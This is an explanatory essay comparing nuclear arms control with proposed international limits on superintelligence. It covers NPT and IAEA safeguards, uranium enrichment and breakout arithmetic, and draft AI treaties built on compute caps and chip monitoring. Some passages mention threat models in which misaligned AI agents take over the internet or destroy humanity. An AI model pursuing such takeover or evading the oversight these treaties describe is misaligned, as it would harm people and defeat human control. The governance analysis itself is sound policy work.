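# The Nuclear Arms Control Analogy for Superintelligence: Keeping AI's Civilian Benefits While Limiting the Race

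## The argument from nuclear rules to limits on superintelligence

The nuclear arms control analogy is an argument for international limits on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. Governments promote nuclear power stations and medical isotopes while restricting nuclear weapons. In its simplest form, the argument is that they could likewise allow and share AI systems that write software, tutor students or help doctors, while agreeing among themselves to restrict the race towards AI far beyond human ability.

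Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system appears to exist yet, and nobody can measure how close a given model is to it. This is one reason proposals for limits often rely on compute, the computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a large model may take 10^25 or more. A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP a developer may use to train one model.

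The comparison draws mainly on two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons, through accounting, monitoring and inspection known as safeguards. Its inspectors mainly watch fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards to verify that promise. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

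### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom write the argument out in steps. Written out, it has five premises, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Nuclear technology and AI both bring large benefits and extreme danger. For AI, the evidence has to cover what people would forgo under limits as well as how likely a catastrophe is without them.
2. Nuclear rules deliver the benefits and limit the danger. The test is what happened in countries that received reactors, training and material for peaceful use, including the ones that went on to seek a bomb.
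3. A line that outsiders can check separates permitted activity from forbidden activity. In the nuclear case the line runs through quantities of fissile material and levels of enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in uranium (a few per cent for most power reactors, about 90 per cent for weapons). What matters is how well the line has held, above all against breakout, a quick move from permitted activity to a prohibited capability before others can respond.
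4. Rival powers accepted the limits. Here the evidence is diplomatic history: what Washington and Moscow signed, under what pressure, and how long it lasted.
5. AI resembles nuclear technology in whichever respects made premises 2 to 4 true. This needs technical work on separability (how far a government can allow the beneficial uses of a technology while it blocks the dangerous ones) and on whether inspectors could find a forbidden training run. It also needs some account of how rivals behave in a race, and the record of the limits on AI that people have already tried.

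If all five hold, states could promote useful AI and restrict superintelligence by agreement.

The heads of two leading AI companies assert premise 1. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also worries that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei sells the technology, so his forecasts are more a reason to look for evidence than evidence themselves.

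Premise 3 is harder to carry over, and people have started to propose building the line into hardware. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group describe a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models but keep making chips that can only run approved ones. The researchers grant that someone who trains a small model on a single computer may escape detection, but they argue that a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips over months or years, which is hard to hide. So the line holds only as long as dangerous AI needs that much hardware, and the researchers say that how long such a pause lasts depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

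As for premise 4, the limits that rivals once accepted are in poor condition. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's NPT review conference ended without consensus.

Whether limits on superintelligence are desirable, whether they are technically possible and whether states would accept them are separate questions, but people who argue about AI often treat them as one. Someone can believe that superintelligence is dangerous enough to limit and still doubt that inspectors could catch cheating, or think inspection fairly easy and doubt that Washington and Beijing would ever sign a treaty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause in AI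 development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. The last two bear only on desirability. The first assumes that an authoritarian rival would continue development during a pause, which a verified treaty would aim to prevent.

### Five nuclear models

"Govern AI like nuclear technology" can mean at least five things: inspection, a bargain over access, limits between rivals, international ownership, and deterrence.

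OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has favoured an inspection model since May 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by chief executive Sam Altman with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deploys a system. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would develop models without licences or audits, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever judged the risks of 2023 systems to be comparable to those of other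 internet technologies.

The lower half of this scheme matches the nuclear comparison well enough, since ordinary AI is left alone, but the upper half does not. IAEA safeguards are meant to keep states without nuclear weapons from building them, whereas OpenAI's authority would supervise companies while they build superintelligence. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever considered stopping it and thought that would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the cost of building it falls every year, more groups keep joining in, and even a global surveillance regime might fail to stop them. They also suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year, which is closer to arms control. The scheme also proposes inspections without a comparable treaty. IAEA inspectors enter a country's plants because its government has agreed to let them in, usually as its side of the NPT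 bargain. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever do not say what a government would receive for opening its best laboratories to foreigners.

Altman has returned to the idea several times. In Abu Dhabi in June 2023, he again suggested an agency like the IAEA. *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (Gambrell, 2023) quotes him on the need to manage the risks and "still get to enjoy those tremendous benefits". At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, he said that early versions of "true superintelligence" may be only a couple of years away (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). He added that the world "may need something like the IAEA" for international coordination, and especially for its ability to respond rapidly as circumstances change.

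The New Delhi version is looser than the one from 2023, with no threshold, audits or inspection powers. Altman stressed speed most, which is an odd quality to look for in the IAEA. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* reported in 2023 that the agency struggled to keep up with its inspections, by its own director general's account. Altman also warned in New Delhi that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", but did not explain how a central inspectorate would fit with the decentralised power he was recommending. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Washington endorsed the summit's declaration, which suggests some openness to voluntary cooperation, but opposed formal structures for global AI governance.

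A more definite version leaked in October 2026, when The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), which relays the story, the first was an IAEA-style body that would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of compute. The second would merge the leading laboratories into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In the third, one company reaches self-improving AI first and cuts its rivals off from chips, an outcome Altman called "terrible". He reportedly favoured the first, and OpenAI planned to choose within a year which path to back.

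The bargain model is based on the NPT, with states giving something up in exchange for access to the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes two academic versions. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together deny non-member states essential inputs such as advanced chips. "NPT+", from Emery-Xu and colleagues, would combine limited proliferation of advanced AI with norms for its use and a mechanism for sharing benefits. Draft treaties of this type now exist. A recurring complaint, also made about the NPT, is that a club of advanced states sets the terms and gives everyone else a lower rank.

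Treaties between rivals work differently. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept a large arsenal and agreed to limit its size. Amodei's plan for "pacing the frontier" comes nearest to this. Its last step is for democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate as far as possible, given how hard it is to verify compliance. An Italian commentary, il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, likens the plan to the SALT agreements of the 1970s on missile numbers and calls it a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants to slow progress, not halt it, and to keep export controls on China. The United States and China have agreed to something weaker than SALT. In September 2026 they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) stresses that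 neither comes with verification or enforcement.

The idea of international ownership goes back to the American plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revive this idea too. Altman's CERN scenario resembles it in effect, though CERN is a research laboratory and has never controlled weapons.

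Deterrence needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from trying to build superintelligence because rivals could attack the infrastructure needed to build it. This might restrain a race, but it doesn't give anyone access to useful AI.

The opening comparison, reactors for many countries and bombs for few, describes the NPT and the IAEA, whose rules mostly bind states that never had the bomb. But the race to superintelligence is among the leaders. The nuclear precedent for restraint among leaders is the treaties between Washington and Moscow, which capped missiles but did not provide for sharing civilian technology. An AI agreement meant to preserve civilian benefits and slow the leaders would need to combine the two approaches, and no single nuclear treaty has done both well.

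### What the scholarship supports

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, made the fullest survey of academic work on the comparison. The search covered two citation databases, a preprint archive and the open web, in English only. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defined broadly enough to let in the Cold War space race. Hatz dropped works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations, along with those that only sought to extend existing law to AI weapons. Forty-three remained. Since each had to draw lessons from nuclear history to get in, the number says little about how many scholars find the analogy sound. The works fall into four problem areas:

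- The early years of a transformative technology. Ord, for instance, found that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's secrecy, and concluded that AI developers should not count on secrecy to buy time for safety work at the last moment.
- International security and strategy, which includes the deterrence proposals and work on racing.
- International institutions and agreements, where the "IAEA for AI" gets most of its support and most of its criticism. Baker is among the more hopeful, and thinks inspectors could bring verification down to a difficulty that nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided they concentrate on chips.
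- Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from reactor licensing, accident reporting and liability law. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. It is also the one area where no rival has to consent to anything.

Critics of the analogy point to substantial differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. Software is easier to hide than uranium, and even chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes. AI also changes faster than institutions can adapt, and governments do not share a view of its danger as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and modify its trained parameters, which has no nuclear counterpart.

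Hatz accepts most of this but replies that the analogy can still be useful. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which strategists use to describe an AI stand-off and to see more exactly where the two cases differ. Its warnings can even depend on those differences, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The analogy also widens the range of options that people will discuss, since serious officials once proposed putting atomic energy under the control of an international body.

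This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it does not show that a nuclear-style treaty would work for AI. Hatz does not claim that it does, and says that copying a policy directly would require close similarity between the two cases. A concept can describe a stand-off that later collapses. Warnings, if anything, count against copying. Governments discussed the boldest option in the nuclear record, the plan of 1946, but failed to adopt it. All three uses would still be valuable if every AI treaty broke down, so they cannot be evidence for premise 5.

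The critics' list of differences does not settle premise 5 either, because a difference matters only if it affects something that made the nuclear rules work. The leading role of private companies may matter fairly little, since governments already license and inspect private firms that run reactors. The ease of copying a released model probably matters a great deal, because no government can recall the copies and an inspector who counts chips would not see them. Judging which differences matter requires knowing why the nuclear rules worked as far as they did, and the evidence on that is thin. Hatz notes, following Ord and also Zaidi and Dafoe, that there is only one nuclear case and no way to observe how it would have gone without the treaties.

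## How nuclear rules tell civilian work from weapons work

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice a country can make only by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both methods require special plants that few countries have. The material is also fairly easy to track, because inspectors can weigh it and measure its composition, and nobody can copy it. These properties let a treaty allow reactors and forbid bombs with some hope of catching cheats. People who want limits on AI often look for the same properties in advanced chips.

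### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Most power reactors therefore run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, far below weapons grade.

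The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by their tiny difference in mass. Today's plants use centrifuges that spin a uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. Each machine does very little, so operators chain hundreds or thousands of them together. Few companies enrich uranium commercially. The three major producers are Orano, Rosatom and Urenco, and China has a large domestic supplier, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

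Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), judges reprocessing more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal. Iran has a large power reactor but no reprocessing plant, so he treats uranium as its only current route to a home-made bomb.

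Uranium enriched to 5 per cent uranium-235 is useless as an explosive. At 20 per cent a bomb is possible in theory but would be too heavy to be practical, and the IAEA classes uranium at or above that level as highly enriched. Plutonium has no comparable safe grade. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* classes all plutonium as "direct use" material, except plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238. This means that a weapon-maker could use it without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The physical barrier for plutonium is therefore the need to separate it in a reprocessing plant. Once a country has done that, only inspection and the country's own intentions keep the plutonium out of a weapon.

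### How much of the work a civilian plant has already done

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses in kilograms of the product, waste and feed, and xp, xt and xf are their shares of uranium-235. The function V gives the value per kilogram, which is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets purer in either direction. The SWU figure is the total value of the product and waste minus the value of the feed.

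Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium (90 per cent uranium-235) from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves waste that is 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The plant only sorts atoms, so the same amount of uranium-235 must come out as went in. It therefore needs (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed and leaves about 217 kg of waste. V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, then subtracting the feed's total from the other two, gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

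The same formula gives the work that remains if the plant starts from uranium that someone has already enriched:

| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU still to do | Share of the 193 SWU already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 218 | 193 | none |
| Reactor fuel, 4.5% | 21 | 60 | 69% |
| Limit of low enrichment, 20% | 4.6 | 18 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 98% |

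These figures assume 0.3 per cent waste at every stage. If the operator stops stripping the second-stage waste once it falls to natural grade and reuses it as feed, the share of the enrichment work already done at 4.5 per cent rises to 76 per cent, so "roughly three quarters" is fair. Holdren's own example, from 5 per cent to 93 per cent, gives 71 per cent.

Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 4.5 per cent takes more work than enriching it from 4.5 to 90 per cent, because most of the effort goes into reducing the amount of material. By the time the uranium reaches 4.5 per cent, the plant has discarded about 197 of the original 218 kg, so the later stages have much less to process.

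Instruments can easily tell uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent from uranium enriched to 90 per cent, but a country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel and a working enrichment plant has already done most of the enrichment work needed for bomb material. Breakout means quickly doing the rest. The time it takes is roughly the remaining separative work divided by the plant's capacity.

The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing that from uranium already enriched to 4.5 per cent takes about 1,660 separative work units (SWU) and some 600 kg of material, around 3 per cent of the fuel that a large reactor needs in a year. The World Nuclear Association puts the enrichment for one such reactor at about 140,000 SWU a year, and a plant of that size could do 1,660 SWU in four or five days. This calculation leaves out the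 time to rearrange the centrifuges, turn the gas into metal and build the weapon. Holdren reports estimates of a month to a year for building the weapon. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium at 60 per cent before the American strikes of June 2025, and by Holdren's figures each weapon's worth would need only another 110 to 140 SWU.

Civilian demand for enrichment is also much larger than military demand, so a limit on plant size is a poor way to tell civilian work from weapons work. Before the strikes, Iran could do an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Holdren points out that this was too little to fuel Iran's one power reactor, which would need about 150,000, but enough in theory for about six simple bombs a year, or twice as many of a more efficient design.

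Breakout time is a limited guide to policy. *Nuclear 101*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes that breakout time matters only once a government has decided to seek a weapon, and that states are unlikely to base real decisions on it. It is still useful for judging how much warning the rules provide.

### What the NPT promotes and forbids

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, and five of them contain most of the bargain.

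- **Article I** binds the nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage a state without them to get them.
- **Article II** binds all the other parties. They promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", and not to seek help in making them.
- **Article III** requires the states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Every party also promises not to supply such states with fissionable material, or with equipment specially designed to make or process it, unless safeguards cover the material.
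- **Article IV** recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. Parties that are able to help others do so must co-operate, with particular regard for developing countries.
- **Article VI** commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no date and provides for no inspectors.

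The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition, and countries that exploded their first device later cannot qualify. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

Article II of the treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, because a device for digging a harbour would also work as a bomb. India, which is outside the treaty, called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. For everything short of an explosive, the treaty's rules depend on purpose rather than on the physical line in the table above. No article sets a maximum enrichment level or bans reprocessing, so a state without nuclear weapons may enrich as far as it likes if the material is under safeguards and the work is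 peaceful.

Governments disagree about how far the right to peaceful nuclear energy goes. On 1 May 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) claimed an inalienable right to a full national fuel cycle and accused a group of states of artificially linking parts of it to weapons. The treaty's text offers some support for Iran's claim, because Article IV covers the "production" of nuclear energy as well as its use. But the treaty also ties the right to Article II, the pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a country that enriches uranium to 60 per cent with no reactor that needs it gives others reason to ask what the uranium is for.

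Exporters have responded by sharing the products of enrichment more freely than the technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting states, has published guidelines since 1978 that include special controls on enrichment plants. Commercial ownership can also be limited to the products. According to the World Nuclear Association, the French-based Eurodif plant had five national owners, including Iran, who were entitled to a share of the output but had no access to the technology. Partners in Russia's international enrichment centre at Angarsk have the same terms. In practice, this makes it harder to turn civilian work into weapons work, since a country that only buys fuel has no centrifuges to enrich uranium for a bomb, but Iran complains about the arrangement.

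The IAEA's double role is older than the treaty. Its Statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. The drafters also foresaw the stockpile problem, so for projects under the agency's control, the Statute lets it require countries to deposit surplus fissionable material with it.

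Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that the treaty's parties still disagree over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports, though the treaty remains in force.

### How safeguards work

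The model for safeguards agreements under the NPT is a document that specialists call INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of being caught early. The main method is bookkeeping:

1. The state sets up a national system of accounts for its nuclear material. Safeguards do not apply to mines or ore processing, and the full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough to become fuel or go into an enrichment plant.
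2. Each plant forms one or more "material balance areas". The state reports every change of inventory, within 30 days of the end of the month, and periodically takes a physical stock.
3. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, weigh and sample the material themselves, and use seals and surveillance equipment to check that nothing moves between visits.
4. The IAEA works out the "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 300 and ships 280, it should hold 520. If the stocktake finds 515, then 5 kg is missing from the books.

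Missing material does not prove theft, because every measurement has an error, and the IAEA has to state how accurate its figures are. The error matters most at big plants. At a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error would be 8 kg, the loss the IAEA most wants to detect.

The IAEA calls that amount a "significant quantity", meaning roughly the amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses and are not the minimum for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it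 did the same, and it is already short of money. Moore thinks the higher figure arguably leaves a gap in the system.

The faster a state could turn its nuclear material into weapon parts, the more often inspectors visit. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of them, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The 2001 IAEA glossary accordingly set detection goals of one month for separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may relax these goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

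Inspection goals match the speed of weapons work least closely for bomb-grade metal, where timing matters most. A state could turn this metal into finished components within ten days, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still arrive too late. The IAEA was still using that goal in July 2025, when it reminded Iran of it and said that verification of Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

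These checks work best on material that a state has declared. Inspectors also have to look for undeclared material and plants, which is harder. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol to widen inspectors' access. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

### Exceptions and exits

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, and each of the five can veto any amendment to the treaty. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to the lack of safeguards during the negotiations in 1967, according to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. Their concern was partly commercial, since inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not those of the five. All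 five have since made "voluntary offers", under which each state gives the IAEA a list of civilian sites, the agency picks some to inspect, and the state can later withdraw material. For 2024 the agency concluded that material at the selected sites had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. These inspections may reassure foreign competitors, but they do not limit anyone's arsenal.

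Even states without nuclear weapons can lawfully take nuclear material out of inspectors' reach. The IAEA's Statute rules out any military use of the agency's assistance, but the NPT bans only nuclear explosives. INFCIRC/153 therefore lets a state remove material from safeguards for a military purpose such as submarine propulsion, once it has made an arrangement with the IAEA and promised not to use the material in weapons.

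If the IAEA cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's Statute, the board can also suspend assistance, ask for materials back and recommend that members suspend a persistent violator's privileges. Because of these powers, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) is nearly but not entirely right to conclude that the agency has no authority to act directly. The Security Council decides on sanctions or force, and each of its five permanent members has a veto.

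Article X also allows any party to withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and its safeguards agreement ends when it leaves. A government could therefore build enrichment plants under Article IV, accumulate uranium in full view of inspectors, and then give notice. On paper, it could enrich that stock to weapons grade in far less than three months, so other states would have to respond before the withdrawal took effect.

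## Draft agreements that apply nuclear rules to AI

Several draft agreements for AI borrow from nuclear treaties. Most would control AI chips in roughly the way that nuclear rules control fissile material. Some would stop everyone from building superintelligence, while others would let companies keep building more powerful AI under supervision. The strictest of them would make a state give up its AI chips before withdrawing, whereas a state that leaves the NPT can keep its enrichment plants.

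### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in conference proceedings, which keeps the main thresholds but omits the treaty text. They start from expert estimates that put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and note that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. They want a halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

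The United States and China would lead, because most frontier AI development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and adjust the thresholds, and either government could veto its decisions. Other states could join the coalition, but could vote only if the Council admitted them as members.

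This arrangement gives the two leaders a reason to sign, but it could weaken inspections. The Council must approve every challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) it works by unanimous consensus. Read literally, that lets either founder block an inspection on its own territory, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself. Each founder would have to make up for blocked inspections with its own intelligence services, which the treaty text commits both to using.

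The treaty text defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the text adds a presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The NPT, by contrast, relies on the purpose of the work.

| Training compute | Rule in the treaty text |
|---|---|
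| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing. Only techniques on an approved list are allowed, and the Technical Body can order a pause. |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the Technical Body grants an exemption, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology |
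| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The cap is low by recent standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose a level they expect to be safe, with some room for better algorithms, and they call their numbers guesses. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as precedent for a limit below existing practice. They cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as precedent for a numerical cap.

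A second limit applies to hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed and efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

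An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the reporting threshold easily, but would take a very long time to reach the banned level. The same arithmetic gives about ten weeks for 10^23 FLOP, so the limit on further training of existing models is much easier to break in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that the hardware limit might have to come down, perhaps to eight H100s.

### Research that members would have to stop

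A compute cap loses force if developers keep learning to train better models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so their draft restricts research as well. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites, outside monitored facilities
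- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would class such work as banned or as controlled, meaning open to its review. Members would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop progress. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

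The nuclear precedent here is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. This precedent gives only modest support. American courts never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues also concede that knowledge of AI methods is spread across the private sector, so a government would be trying to contain what many people already know.

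### What would stay in use

Existing models would remain available, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running services such as ChatGPT on monitored chips, and factories could keep making the chips. Researchers could build specialised systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science or climate modelling, as long as their work did not advance general abilities. Because open-weight models cannot be recalled, the draft lets people use them but limits how much more they may train them.

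Scher and colleagues designed this freeze around the AI of 2025, and judged that August that running existing models would do little to help anyone build superintelligence. They warned that if a developer trained a model that could cause catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which is more intrusive. That situation may be closer now. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. The draft's rules on chip use mainly aim to catch hidden training and research, so they would do little about a model like that. Because the freeze leaves existing models in place, a treaty signed in 2027 would preserve more dangerous AI than one signed in 2025.

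### Force, withdrawal and the authors' doubts

Any member with credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", whether or not that state had signed. Except in emergencies, it would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a facility, and the other members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. The NPT has no comparable clause. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence proposal, would rely on the same threat without a treaty.

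Scher and colleagues support the clause with cases such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, powerful states attacked a much weaker one, so these examples are poor evidence of what would happen if the United States or China broke the agreement. A violation by either of these founders is the one that matters most to the other.

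A member could withdraw on the same grounds as under the NPT, but with 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or send them abroad to a place the Council approves. After leaving, it would still be subject to protective actions. On paper, these rules close the NPT's withdrawal gap. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty that goes so far, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger measures that they left out, such as switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently shut off each other's chips.

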